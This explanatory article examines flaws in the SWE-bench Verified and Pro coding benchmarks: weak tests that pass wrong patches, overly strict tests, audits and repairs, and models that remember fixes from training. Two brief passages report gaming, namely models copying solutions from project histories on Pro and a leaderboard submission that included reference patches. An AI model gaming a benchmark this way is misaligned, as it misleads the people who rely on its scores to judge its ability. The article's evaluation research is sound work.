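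SWE-ABS first expands test coverage. GPT-5 receives the issue, the reference patch and the pull request's tests, and writes additional tests. It then checks them for requirements that only the reference patch would meet. For one Astropy task, it had written a test that required an exact error message, which it relaxed to require only the important parts, such as the names of the columns involved. Next, a program identifies lines in the same function or class that affect the changed lines or depend on them, and checks which of those lines no test executes. GPT-5 then writes tests to reach them.

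The mutation stage deals with faults in code that the tests do reach. GPT-5 writes up to two *mutants* per task, which are altered versions of the reference patch meant to contain a subtle fault that the original tests miss. In one task, Astropy, a library for astronomers, must accept the word "NO" as a marker for missing data in any capitalization. A mutant accepts "NO" and "no" but rejects "No", which the original tests never try. Three language models vote on whether each mutant concerns the issue and whether it behaves differently from the reference. On 100 mutants that people also labelled, the automatic verdict on equivalence matched the human one 98% of the time. GPT-5 then writes another test to reject any faulty mutant that passes all the tests so far, and loosens any test that rejects a mutant equivalent to the reference.

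Yu and colleagues ran the new tests on every passing patch from the top 30 agents on the Verified leaderboard at the end of 2025. The tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches (19.8%), including at least one patch in 251 of the 500 tasks. Resolve rates fell by 14.6 percentage points on average. The top score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and the agents' ranking changed. On 150 tasks from SWE-bench Pro that at least one agent had solved, the average drop was 16.5 points. Pro is much harder for agents, but its tests don't seem any better at catching wrong patches.

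About 70% of the drop in resolve rates came from the first set of tests, which GPT-5 wrote after being given the issue and the reference patch. Those tests lowered resolve rates by 10.3 points. The coverage stage increased the drop to 11.3 points, and the mutant stage increased it to 14.6. UTBoost's tests rejected 105 of the same patches. Much of the gap between the two results is probably because UTBoost used an older model, which didn't see the reference patch when it wrote the tests.

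Two of the researchers examined 100 of the rejected patches and attributed 47 to logic errors and 35 to incomplete fixes. Seven had mismatched data types, six mishandled an extreme case such as an empty input, one had a count that was off by one, and four had other faults.

Some of these patches are clearly wrong. In Sphinx, a documentation tool that prints Python expressions, an agent's patch turned "A[()]" into "A[]", which isn't valid Python. In a SymPy task, programmers who subclassed Permutation got back objects of the original class. The agent fixed the main way of creating a permutation but missed several others, so some operations still returned the wrong type.

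The main example of a logic error is less clear. Django's administration pages have a "Save as new" button, which copies a record. Django showed the button to users with permission to change records, although copying adds a record. The reference patch checks for permission to add instead. The agent's patch requires both permissions, and Yu and colleagues conclude that the agent fundamentally misunderstood the task. Their test fails the patch because the button stays hidden from a user who can add records but not change them. But the patch does stop users without permission to add records from copying them. If that was the complaint in the issue, the patch fixes it, and the test checks a different case.

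### When the added tests are too strict

That example points to the main objection to SWE-ABS: tests written with the reference patch in view can punish valid alternatives.

Yu and colleagues inspected the new tests for all 500 tasks and judged that 53 tasks had tests tied to details of the reference patch. In one of these tasks, pytest-7205, a testing tool crashed when displaying certain binary data. The reference patch displays the data safely and cuts the text off at 42 characters. The new tests required the output to be no longer than 42 characters, which the issue never mentions, so they rejected patches that fixed the crash but used a different limit.

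The team revised or removed the offending tests before computing the main results, so the 2,184 rejections come from the corrected suite. When the team left out the 53 tasks altogether, the number of rejections fell to 1,683, or 15.2% of all passing patches, and the average drop in resolve rate fell to 11.2 points. The 53 tasks therefore account for 501 rejections, nearly a quarter of the total, even after the corrections. Those tasks may have many wrong patches, or some of the revised tests may still be too strict.

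The paper calls 53 out of 500 a false-negative rate of 10.6%, which is easy to misread. As Wu and colleagues point out, it is the share of tasks with problematic tests. The share of correct patches that the tests reject could be much higher or lower. Measuring that share would require running the tests on patches known to be correct, preferably ones that solve the problem differently from the reference, and counting how many fail. The study of 100 rejected patches doesn't provide this measurement, because its categories are all kinds of error, with none for a correct patch.

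The safeguards in SWE-ABS against overly strict tests are also weaker than they look. The method loosens a test when a mutant that behaves like the reference fails it. But such mutants arise by accident, when GPT-5 tries and fails to write a faulty patch. The paper's example differs from the reference only in a missing comment. No behavioural test could accept one and reject the other, so a mutant like that can't reveal an overly strict test. Human inspection has limits too, since the team kept the disputed numeric-password test for django-10973.

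The 2,184 patches all differ from the reference in behavior that the researchers considered important, but an unknown number of them are acceptable. The figure isn't an upper limit on incorrect patches either, because the new tests can miss faults just as the old ones did. PatchDiff's results would match the 19.8% if a little under half of its undecided patches were wrong. That is plausible, but the two studies looked at different agents, so a match would only weakly support either study's result.

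### Newer models

SWE-ABS covers 29 models on the same minimal scaffold, so weak and strong models can be roughly compared. The added tests reject between 21% and 34% of each model's passing patches. The strongest models are near the low end. The rejection rate is 21% for GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort and 22% for Claude 4.5 Opus, compared with 28% for GPT-4o. The scaffold also seems to matter, since the added tests reject 23% of Claude 4.5 Sonnet's passing patches on the minimal scaffold and 14% in an agent built by the company Sonar.

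These models date from 2025, before the models that score above 96% on Verified. Some evidence on 2026 models comes from a related field, the repair of security flaws. Its tasks and checks differ from SWE-bench's, so the error rates don't apply directly to SWE-bench.

The closest parallel is *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) by Team Atlanta, a group based at Georgia Tech. The group ran ten combinations of agent and model, in versions current in February 2026, on 63 crashes in 24 open-source projects. Each agent had up to three attempts per crash. After each attempt, a script checked whether the patched program compiled, passed the project's existing tests and no longer crashed on the original input. The group then reviewed all 630 resulting patches by hand.

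Of the patches that passed every automatic check, 145 were wrong. The share of passing patches that were wrong ranged from about 20% in the best combination to about 40% in the worst. A 2025 agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet had been wrong about 38% of the time on the same crashes. The most common fault, found in 55 patches, was a change to the program's normal behaviour. Thirty-eight patches stopped the crash without fixing its cause, for example by enlarging a block of memory instead of correcting the calculation that overran it. A patch could have more than one fault. Reviewers disagreed about only four patches.

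Unlike Team Atlanta's script, SWE-bench includes fail-to-pass tests from the developers who fixed the bug, which makes its checks stronger in that respect. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) measured what such tests add, using 112 security-related bugs in C, C++, Go and Rust programs and the tests that developers had added with each fix. Of Claude Opus 4.7's 112 patches, 101 stopped the crash, but 33 of those 101 (32.7%) failed the developers' tests. For the older Claude Sonnet 4.0, the share was 43.7%. The projects' existing tests were little help, since about 95% of Opus 4.7's patches passed them.

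One bug in the set shows what these tests can catch. PHP's range function, which lists the numbers between two limits, crashed when one limit was a decimal number and the other an empty list. A defensive patch that raises an error unless both limits are text stops the crash and passes PHP's existing tests. But the patch also rejects calls with one number and one piece of text, such as range(9.9, '0'), which PHP is supposed to accept. The developers' new test includes this case.

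SWE-bench already uses tests of this kind, so it would have rejected the 33 patches. The 32.7% is the error rate a benchmark would have if it checked only for the crash, and it includes any valid patches that the developers' tests wrongly reject.

The worst figures come from FLAWED ("Fix-Like Artifacts with Embedded Defects"), a project by 1Password, which sells security software and so has a commercial interest in the subject. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 repair six serious flaws in programs such as Chrome and the Linux kernel. They chose flaws whose official repairs touched several files, functions or code paths, and which had become public between March and May 2026, so that the models were unlikely to have seen the fixes in training.

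1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) covers 6,480 attempts by models, but excludes 400 in which the model appeared to have looked up the official patch. Of the rest, 26.0% were clean repairs. Another 20.1% fixed the flaw but changed how the program behaved, for example by rejecting valid input as well as malicious input. The remaining 53.9% left the flaw in place, introduced a new one, or both. Leaving the flaw in place was by far the most common failure, at 49.3% of patches according to TechRadar's *Shock horror — AI-generated security patches fall short*.

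Several design choices lowered these numbers. Some prompts deliberately gave the models wrong information about the cause or the repair. The share of clean repairs was 15% with incorrect guidance and 31% with carefully checked guidance. The numbers also come from only six flaws, chosen for their difficulty, and results varied widely between them. 1Password acknowledges criticism that its constraints may have held the agents back.

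The grading is a bigger problem for measuring false acceptance. The two models that wrote the patches also graded them, and people reviewed the cases where the models disagreed. The 53.9% is therefore a share of all the patches, as judged by language models, not of those that passed a test suite. The study does describe patches that satisfied the tests without removing the cause. In Spring AI, a toolkit for building AI applications, malicious text could reach a component that executes it as code. Both models often filtered out certain characters but left the dangerous component in place, where a differently worded attack might still reach it. 1Password has released all 6,480 patches, so other researchers can run ordinary test suites on them and count how many of the bad ones pass.

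## Correct patches that fail the tests

Developers usually write the tests for a pull request after the fix, so the tests only have to confirm that the fix works. The tests can call a new function by the name the developer chose, or check for the exact wording of a new error message. This causes no trouble within the project, because reviewers see the fix and the tests together. But SWE-bench uses the same tests to grade an agent that has seen neither the name nor the wording, so a correct patch can fail.

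### Unstated details and unstated behaviour

The task pylint-4551 concerns pyreverse, a tool that draws class diagrams of Python programs. A user complained that pyreverse ignored type hints, which are optional notes programmers use to record, for example, that a variable holds text. The issue shows a small class with one type hint and the output the user wanted. The pull request adds a function called get_annotation to read the hints, and one of its test files imports that function by name, although the issue never mentions the name.

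A patch could read the hints correctly inside an existing function or in a new function with a different name. Python would then stop at the test file's import line, before running any tests. Since SWE-bench counts a missing test as failed, the patch would fail all the required tests in that file, including any for features that already worked. The benchmark's designers tried to filter out such tasks by looking for errors about missing names, but they missed this one.

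In sympy-18199, the tests require something the description doesn't mention. SymPy's nthroot_mod function finds the whole numbers x for which xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. A user reported that it misses the answer x = 0 when a is a multiple of p. The user's example was nthroot_mod(17*17, 5, 17), which didn't return 0 even though 0⁵ and 17 × 17 both leave a remainder of 0 when divided by 17.

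The pull request closed three issues, but the benchmark's description contains only this one. The pull request also made nthroot_mod work for composite values of p, which is a much bigger job than adding a missing zero. If p is prime, a has at most two square roots modulo p. With p = 15 and a = 4 there are four (2, 7, 8 and 13), and finding them efficiently takes a different method. OpenAI found that its models often made the described repair correctly but failed the tests for the other two issues.

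OpenAI calls tests like pylint's *narrow*, because they enforce one way of writing the solution, and tests like SymPy's *wide*, because they check functionality beyond the description. Tests can be hidden without having either fault. *Relic* (2026), a paper on teams of AI agents, distinguishes between hidden test instances and hidden requirements. If a program has to read any valid JSON file, an evaluator can fairly test it on an unseen one, but can't fairly test a third format when the specification lists only JSON and CSV.

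Many cases are less clear-cut, because the test checks something users can see but accepts only one of several reasonable results. In django-16667, a date field crashed when someone submitted an enormous year. The issue's reporter asked for the crash to be fixed, but the test passes only if the result is the text "0-0-0". Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, point out that a patch could instead return the submitted values, as Django already does for other invalid dates. Such a patch would fail the test even though it stopped the crash.

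Some of these mismatches arise from how SWE-bench pairs pull requests with issues. In *PAIChecker*, Wang, Xu and He (2026) read the issues, pull requests and discussions for the 500 Verified tasks to check whether each pull request does exactly what its issue asks. They found a mismatch in 68 tasks (13.6%). In 12 tasks, the pull request resolves several issues but the task description gives only one, as in sympy-18199. In another 12, the reporter added details later in the discussion, which agents never see.

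Not all of the 68 tasks reject correct patches. In 30 of them, the pull request itself was incomplete or introduced a new bug, so its tests may be too weak. The study also misses some tests that are too strict, because a pull request can do what the issue asks and still come with a test that imports a function by a name the issue doesn't mention.

### OpenAI's audit of Verified

In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of the 138 Verified tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs of the benchmark. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked every fault they reported.

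The reviewers found material flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). OpenAI's percentages imply that 49 of these had narrow tests, 26 had wide tests, and seven had other problems. OpenAI concluded that the flaws made the tasks extremely difficult or impossible, even for the most capable model or person. All 82 had passed the 2024 review that produced SWE-bench Verified.

The 59.4% doesn't apply to the other 362 tasks. A test that rejects good patches makes a model fail, so a sample of tasks that a model fails will contain an unusually large share of bad tests. Applying the rate to the whole benchmark would give 297 flawed tasks, but o3 consistently solved most of the benchmark.

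Even if every unaudited task is sound, 82 of the 500 tasks (16.4%) are flawed, or 75 (15%) without the seven whose other problems OpenAI does not describe. The true number is probably higher, since o3 could solve a task every time by making the same choice as the reference patch, even though the tests would reject an equally good alternative.

Claude Opus 5 later failed only 15 tasks in total, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82. If all 82 had been impossible, no model could have scored above 83.6%. The reviewers may have overstated how hard some of them were. A model can also infer an unstated requirement from the conventions of a codebase or, as OpenAI's contamination tests suggest, remember it from training. Because a model can pass in these ways even when the issue doesn't specify what the tests require, a high score doesn't show that the tests are fair.

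### Measuring strictness across whole benchmarks

Human audits of this kind are expensive, so Aggarwal and Hu looked for an automatic way to find strict tests. To define strictness, they imagine a group of competent developers who know the project and have read the description, but have not seen the tests or the original fix, and who each write a correct patch. If all of these patches would pass the fail-to-pass tests, the task scores 1 or 2. It scores 3 if the tests require one visible result among several reasonable ones, such as "0-0-0", and 4 if they depend on how the fix was written, as in pylint-4551.

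Two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, score each task from the description and the tests, without the reference patch. The method flags a task only if both models give it at least a 3. On 206 tasks not used to develop the models' instructions, it flagged 100 of the 112 that earlier human audits had found too strict (89%). It also flagged four of the 94 that reviewers had cleared and that nearly all the top agents had solved (4%). Both groups were easy cases, and nobody has measured the method's accuracy on borderline ones.

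The method flagged 117 of the 500 Verified tasks (23%) and 258 of the 731 public Pro tasks (35%). Pro's rate was higher even though its descriptions include requirements and function names that SWE-bench issues often lack. This may be because a review had already removed many unfair tasks from Verified, and because Pro's larger changes probably give its tests more details to check. Aggarwal and Hu had no set of Pro tasks known to be fair, so it is also unknown how often the method wrongly flags a sound Pro task.

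A task can be flagged for a single assertion that would reject one reasonable patch, even if most programmers would make the choice that the test expects. To see how much the strict tests affect scores, Aggarwal and Hu looked at the top 30 submissions on the Verified leaderboard. On average, 31% of these agents had solved each flagged task, compared with 88% for each unflagged task. The gap could arise because the tests reject good patches or because the flagged tasks are harder.

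They therefore had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the disputed requirements in the flagged tasks, then regraded 2,186 patches that had failed only the fail-to-pass tests, and 1,331 (61%) passed. Counting those patches as correct would add between 33 and 60 resolved tasks to each of the 30 agents' totals, with a median of 45, or nine percentage points.

Some of those patches are surely wrong, because loosening any test can let wrong patches through. As a control, the researchers had the model loosen the tests of 79 tasks that neither judge had flagged, and 120 of the 417 patches that had failed (29%) then passed. Five tasks accounted for 96 of the 120. In four of those five, the patches the researchers inspected fixed the reported case but missed a related one that the original test was right to check. Nobody has reviewed all 1,331 patches from the flagged tasks in this way, so Aggarwal and Hu treat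 the gains as an upper bound on the correct patches that the strict tests reject.

The tests that SWE-ABS added to catch wrong patches lowered the scores of 30 top agents on the same benchmark by an average of 14.6 points. The nine-point correction goes in the opposite direction, and both are probably too large because SWE-ABS's own tests were sometimes too strict. So it's hard to tell from these studies whether a typical score on Verified is too high or too low overall, although both corrections change the ranking of nearly all agents.

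### The audit of Pro

OpenAI stopped reporting Verified in February 2026 because of flawed tests and contamination, and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. It then audited the 731 public Pro tasks. An automatic filter analyzed the descriptions, the tests and the models' failed attempts, and flagged 286 suspicious tasks for two further reviews.

In one review, AI agents investigated each task with access to its code, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark). In the other, five experienced engineers examined each task and judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI summarizes both as about 30%. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so any flaws there are missing from both counts. The engineers formed a first opinion without help but could consult the filter's analysis before choosing a final label, which may have made them more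 willing to call a task broken.

OpenAI sorted the flaws into four types:

- An *overly strict test* enforces a detail of the implementation that the description doesn't give. OpenAI had previously called these tests narrow.
- An *underspecified prompt* leaves out behaviour that the tests require and that an agent couldn't reasonably infer. This is the new name for tasks with wide tests.
- A *misleading prompt* points to the wrong behaviour or contradicts the tests. In one task from the OpenLibrary project, described in The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the description asks for one space and the test expects two.
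- *Low-coverage tests* check too little of the requested change, so an incomplete patch can pass.

The share of Pro tasks that may reject correct patches is below 30%, because that figure includes tasks with low-coverage tests, which cause false acceptances. The engineers chose low coverage as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agent-assisted review did so in 4.1%. Excluding those tasks leaves 24.7% by the engineers' count and 23.3% by the agent-assisted review's. The two reviews therefore agree closely on how many tasks may reject a correct patch, and they disagree mostly about low coverage.

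A Pro task from Flipt, a program for switching software features on and off, has a different fault. Its hidden test requires a wrong answer. Flipt's developers had mistakenly made the operator "is not one of" behave exactly like "is one of", and corrected it later. The test dates from before the correction and requires "is not one of" to return false when checking 3 against a list containing 5, 3.14159 and 4. The right result is true, because 3 is not in the list, so an agent that implements the operator correctly fails.

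OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of Pro after less than five months, on July 8, 2026 (the date given in The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*). The research firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped Pro from its ranking of coding agents in June, for a different reason. According to The Decoder, it had found some models copying solutions from the projects' histories.

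OpenAI had a commercial interest in the verdict. Its coding tool with GPT-5.5 had scored 31 points on Pro in Artificial Analysis's ranking, compared with 64 to 84 on the other tests. But the strongest support for the audit comes from Scale AI, which built Pro and had an interest in defending it.

### Scale AI's repairs

In October 2026, Scale AI and Reflection AI released a revised benchmark, described in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026). They repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89, which together make up 66% of the benchmark. But 223 of the repaired tasks needed changes only to their grading files, such as scripts that ran far more tests than necessary.

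In 141 tasks, the tests required behaviour, names or files that the instructions never stated, which is the closest match to OpenAI's concern. In another 15, the instructions contradicted the tests. Together, these make 156 tasks, or 21%, close to the share OpenAI's reviewers found.

| Audit | Benchmark | Tasks with a main fault that can reject a correct patch | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, minimum | Verified | 75 of 500 | 15% |
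| Aggarwal and Hu | Verified | 117 of 500 | 23% |
| OpenAI, agent-assisted | Pro | about 170 of 731 | 23% |
| OpenAI, engineers | Pro | about 181 of 731 | 25% |
| Dan and colleagues | Pro | 156 of 731 | 21% |
| Aggarwal and Hu | Pro | 258 of 731 | 35% |

Aggarwal and Hu report the highest figures for each benchmark, as expected, because their definition counts a task if even one reasonable patch would fail. Dan and colleagues count each task only once, under its main repair, so their figure leaves out tasks where an unstated requirement was a secondary problem. It also leaves out faults in the grading software, which can fail a correct patch whatever the tests contain.

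One such fault affected a Flipt task in which any correct patch must also update a sample configuration file. The hidden test patch edits the same file. If the agent had already changed that file, the grading script couldn't apply the test patch, and the agent's patch failed before any test ran. Clashes of this kind caused 44 runs to fail across Claude Opus 5 and another model, GLM-5.3.

In a task from vuls, a security scanner, the agent has to list the applications installed on a Mac. The hidden test includes an application whose name the scanner can't read, stored in a folder called Sample.app, and expects the answer "Sample". Some agents fell back to the folder name, as instructed, and reported "Sample.app". No agent solved the task until the instructions were revised to mention removing the ".app" ending. All five systems that Dan and colleagues compared then solved it. Failures like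 these are weak evidence about skill, because the agents could do the work once they were told what was wanted.

### What to do with a flawed task

The easiest remedy is to report a second score without the flawed tasks. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that every leaderboard should do this where a cleaner subset exists, and should also publish its audit results and the hidden requirements its tests assume. When Wang, Xu and He left out their 68 mismatched tasks, scores rose by 2.8 percentage points on average, and 84 of 131 agents changed rank, mostly by one or two places. However, agents tend to fail the flawed tasks, so removing them leaves an easier set on which top scores bunch together sooner.

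When a task description left out something that the tests required, Dan and colleagues usually rewrote it and kept the task. If the reference patch added behaviour that a hidden test checked, the new description had to state that behaviour, but not how the patch implemented it. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference patch, then wrote a solution from the new description. The team released the edit only if that solution passed the hidden tests. A passing solution is good evidence that a capable programmer can pass the repaired task without guessing.

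Users who report a crash rarely say what should happen instead, and working that out from the codebase is part of a programmer's job. Rewriting the instructions changes the task by leaving the agent less of this to work out. Dan and colleagues also found 22 Pro tasks whose instructions gave away parts of the solution or the tests, including one that identified the block of code to change. Adding "call the function get_annotation" to pylint-4551 would make its test passable, but it would also reveal part of the reference patch's design. Dan and colleagues discarded tasks that could be fixed only by revealing such details.

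A deeper problem is that descriptions written to match the tests can repeat the tests' mistakes. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, required three language models to agree that each description gave a competent engineer enough information to pass. The writers and reviewers had all seen the hidden tests, so the descriptions were not independent of the tests. If a test expects an arbitrary or mistaken result, a description copied from it makes that result a requirement. Every agent can then pass, but the benchmark still doesn't measure whether the user's problem was solved.

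Loosening the tests leaves the user's request unchanged. For django-16667, a looser test could accept any sensible return value as long as the form no longer crashes. Somebody then has to decide which values are sensible, and it's easy to accept too many. Aggarwal and Hu required every loosened test to fail on the unrepaired code and pass with the reference patch. One of their tests for a pylint task met both conditions but accepted any absolute file path containing the word "pylint", including /tmp/pylint, which nothing in the issue justified. Because of this risk, Dan and colleagues refused to weaken tests and discarded tasks whose tests were at fault.

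That policy seems stricter than necessary, because a careful editor can loosen a test that is too strict or tighten one that is too lenient. *Longtail-SWE* (2026), a set of 202 tasks in less common programming languages, includes a repair of each kind. In one task, three patches met the stated requirement but failed because they didn't convert some data the same way as the reference patch, and they passed after the tests were repaired. In another, the original tests checked only a few of the types that needed changing and accepted a patch that had missed several others. The repaired tests check more of the types. Repairs like these take longer than deleting an assertion, since the editor has to understand what the project requires.

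OpenAI wants experienced developers to write new tasks specifically for testing models. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) partly follows this approach. It still takes its tasks from open-source repositories, but the projects' maintainers write the grading criteria, and a patch that fails an essential criterion scores zero. A maintainer who knows that strangers will attempt the task can allow for different solutions, which someone writing an ordinary pull request has no reason to do. The work is expensive. Cognition also sells a coding agent and ranks its own model on the benchmark.

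Purpose-built graders have faults too. *Veritas* (2026) reports an audit of 82 tasks from the Agents' Last Exam benchmark, each with its own grading program. The auditors ran correct and incorrect answers through these programs and confirmed that in 27 tasks the program accepted a wrong answer or rejected a right one. One grader was meant to check a list of genes for accuracy, but it checked only the genes that belonged on the list, so adding wrong genes didn't lower an agent's score.

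## What a resolve rate says about an agent's ability

Weak tests raise an agent's score, and overly strict tests lower it. These two faults can nearly cancel in a single resolve rate, but they can also make a worse agent score higher than a better one.

### Three numbers behind one score

Let C be the share of tasks for which an agent writes a correct patch. Let a be the chance that an incorrect patch passes the tests, and b the chance that a correct patch fails them. On a share C of the tasks the patch is correct, and a fraction 1 − b of those patches pass. On the remaining 1 − C the patch is incorrect or missing, and a fraction a of those pass. The resolve rate R is the sum:

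**R = C(1 − b) + (1 − C)a**

Take two invented agents:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with a correct patch, C | 70% | 66% |
| Chance that an incorrect patch passes, a | 30% | 50% |
| Chance that a correct patch fails, b | 10% | 5% |
| Tasks passed with a correct patch, C(1 − b) | 63% | 62.7% |
| Tasks passed with an incorrect patch, (1 − C)a | 9% | 17% |
| Resolve rate, R | 72% | 79.7% |

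Agent A loses seven points to false rejections and gains nine from false acceptances, so its resolve rate is two points above its true rate of correct repairs. Anyone who checked only that net difference would think the tests were fine. Agent B loses about three points and gains 17. Its resolve rate is almost eight points higher than Agent A's, even though it correctly fixes fewer bugs.

The two agents' error rates differ even though they took the same tests, because a and b depend on the patches as well as the tests. One agent's wrong patches may fail only on unusual inputs, while another's crash at once. An agent that guesses a project's naming conventions well, or remembers the names in the reference patch, will have a lower b than an equally skilled agent that doesn't.

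If two agents did have the same a and b, subtracting one score from the other would give

**R₁ − R₂ = (C₁ − C₂)(1 − a − b)**

If two agents have the same error rates, the better agent still scores higher as long as a correct patch is more likely to pass than an incorrect one. The errors only shrink the gap. With agent A's error rates, a ten-point difference in correct patches becomes a six-point difference in scores. The ranking can reverse only if the agents' error rates differ.

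Rearranging the first formula gives C = (R − a)/(1 − a − b), a correction that epidemiologists also use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect medical test. A resolve rate of 80% corresponds to 83% correct patches with agent A's error rates and 67% with agent B's, so a reader can't determine the share of correct patches from the resolve rate alone.

The published audits don't give the value of a either. They mostly report the share of passing patches that are wrong, which is (1 − C)a/R. For agent A that share is 12.5%, although 30% of its incorrect patches pass. The share also changes with the agent's ability, even when the tests stay the same. With agent A's values of a and b, 57% of passing patches are wrong for an agent that gets 20% of tasks right, compared with 1.7% for one that gets 95% right.

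The share of passes that are incorrect can fall even when incorrect patches pass more often, as a comparison of two audits suggests. Aleithan and colleagues attributed 78 of an early agent's 251 passes (31%) to weak tests. The tests that Yu and colleagues added for SWE-ABS rejected 2,184 of 11,041 passes by 30 later agents (20%). If all of those verdicts were right and no correct patch failed, the early agent got about 2,121 of its 2,294 attempts wrong, and less than 4% of its incorrect patches passed. On the same assumptions, the later agents got about 6,143 of their 15,000 attempts wrong, and 36% of their incorrect patches passed. If 10% of correct patches failed, the later figure would rise to 42% and the early one would barely change.

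Some of the difference comes from the methods, since one team read patches and the other ran new tests, on different sets of tasks. But it also makes sense that a, the share of wrong patches that pass the tests, would rise as agents improve. In 2024 an agent's failed patches were probably often so wrong that any test would catch them. A strong agent's failed patches are more often nearly correct, and a thin test suite lets those through.

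### How far the rankings move

Yu and colleagues re-ranked the top 30 agents on SWE-bench Verified with UTBoost's added tests and with their own. They compared each new ranking with the old one by Spearman's rank correlation:

**ρ = 1 − 6(d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²) / (n(n² − 1))**

Here n is the number of agents, and each d is the number of places one agent moved between the two rankings. A value of 1 means the rankings have the same order, and 0 means there is no relation between them.

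| Added tests | Agents that changed place | ρ | Typical move |
|---|---|---|---|
| UTBoost | 24 of 30 | 0.98 | 1.7 places |
| SWE-ABS, without the 53 tasks whose tests were too strict | 25 of 30 | 0.86 | 4.6 places |
| SWE-ABS, with those tests repaired | 30 of 30 | 0.82 | 5.2 places |

The last column is the root mean square of d, calculated from the published ρ using the formula. An appendix to the same paper gives ρ as 0.79 instead of 0.82 for the full set of tests, which would make the typical move 5.6 places.

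The number of agents that change rank is a poor measure of how much a ranking has changed. UTBoost's tests moved 24 agents but hardly changed the overall order, because the agents' scores are so close that losing two or three tasks drops an agent one place. The correlation between the old and new rankings is a better measure, and it fell a good deal under SWE-ABS's tests.

TRAE, an agent from ByteDance, originally led the table with 78.8%, and live-SWE-agent, running Google's Gemini 3 Pro, came second with 77.4%. Under the new tests, TRAE lost 16.6 points and fell to fifth, while live-SWE-agent lost 12.0 and took first, 3.2 points ahead of TRAE. Atlassian's agent fell from third to eighth. The losses of the original top five differed by up to 4.6 points, more than the 2.4 points that had separated their scores, so their original order was very unlikely to hold.

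Even with perfect tests, that order would have been doubtful because of chance in which tasks were selected. If the 500 tasks are like a random sample from a larger pool, a score near 78% has a standard error of about 1.9 points, which is more than TRAE's original lead. Testing two agents on the same tasks cancels some of this error when their scores are compared, but not all of it.

The new ranking may not be right, since some of SWE-ABS's tests may still reject correct patches that differ from the reference. That would favour agents whose patches resemble the reference, including any agent that has memorized it. But the comparison does show that a lead of a few points on Verified depends on which reasonable set of tests the evaluator runs.

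### Remembered fixes

An agent can also submit a correct patch without having worked it out, if its model saw the fix in training. SWE-bench's tasks come from public repositories, and AI developers train their models on public code. Brand and Denain found that half of the issues in Verified date from 2020 or earlier, so the fixes, the release notes and discussions of both have had years to reach a training set.

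OpenAI first saw signs of contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that it had judged almost impossible. One of them, django-14725, is to add a way to stop a group of web forms from creating new records. The hidden tests require a parameter called edit_only, a name that the issue doesn't specify. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had an edit_only parameter, "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2", and decided to implement it. (Django introduced it in version 4.1.) The model still had to write working code, but it remembered the name, and the tests would have failed an equally good patch that used a different one. In the formula, contamination lowers b.

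To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task in Verified. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the task's number, its description, the reference patch and the tests. GPT-5 had 15 turns to draw out details and could change its approach based on the answers. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new task-specific information had appeared. If the rating was "strong", a second judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't given the answer away. People also read the examples OpenAI published.

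All three models reproduced parts of some fixes or issue texts. Given only the number of a Django task, Gemini produced the old and new versions of Django's username validation pattern and the line numbers of the change. Claude named the file and function behind an Astropy fix and quoted a code comment word for word.

GPT-5.2's example shows less exact recall than OpenAI suggests. The task is to stop Django from querying its database when a login has no username. From a fragment of the issue, the model recalled the new check, and OpenAI describes the output as the exact reference patch. The wording of the check matches, but its position doesn't. Some sites identify people by another field, such as an email address, and Django's code reads that field if the username is empty. The reference patch puts the new check after that step. GPT-5.2, which called its version approximate, put it before,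 so a login on those sites that supplied only an email address and a password would fail.

These probes show that contamination exists, but not how much. OpenAI published no count of affected tasks. Its interrogator had the answers, which a normal run never provides, and a model that can recite a fix when questioned may not use it while working. The amount can't be determined from the 31 tasks either, because GPT-5.2 may have solved some of them by guessing well and may also have remembered fixes for easier tasks.

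To look for copying, the SWE-bench team used a script that removed the comments from each patch submitted to the leaderboard and checked whether the patch contained every block of changes in the reference patch verbatim. On Verified, an average of 6.7% of an agent's patches matched, or about 34 in 500, and no normal submission exceeded 13%. One submission matched on 78.7%, but its developers had apparently uploaded a file for the full benchmark with reference patches mixed in. Of the 500 patches that counted, 16 matched.

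So the agents on that leaderboard weren't reproducing whole fixes from memory, but the test can't show much more than that. Many reference patches are only a few lines long, and two programmers working independently will often write the same few lines, so a match doesn't prove memorization. The test would also miss a model that remembers edit_only and writes the rest itself, because its patch would not match.

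A cleaner check uses issues newer than the model. Aleithan and colleagues collected issues from November 2023 to August 2024, after the training cut-offs of the models they tested, and excluded those that contained a solution. AutoCodeRover, an agent running GPT-4o, resolved 3.83% of the new set, compared with 18.83% of the original benchmark. A simple system built on GPT-3.5 rose from 0.17% to 0.55%. The newer issues may have been harder, and excluding issues that contain solutions also lowers scores, so it is unclear how much of AutoCodeRover's drop is due to memorization.

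### Fixes in the issue, and fixes on the web

Sometimes the user who reports a bug also says how to fix it. In one SymPy task, the issue includes the exact code that the developers later merged. Aleithan and colleagues call this a solution leak. They found it behind 82 of the early agent's 251 passing patches, including 37 of the 112 on Verified.

Their count is probably too high for the benchmark's standard set-up, which gives models only the issue itself. They included solutions that appear in the comments under an issue because they thought models receive the comments too.

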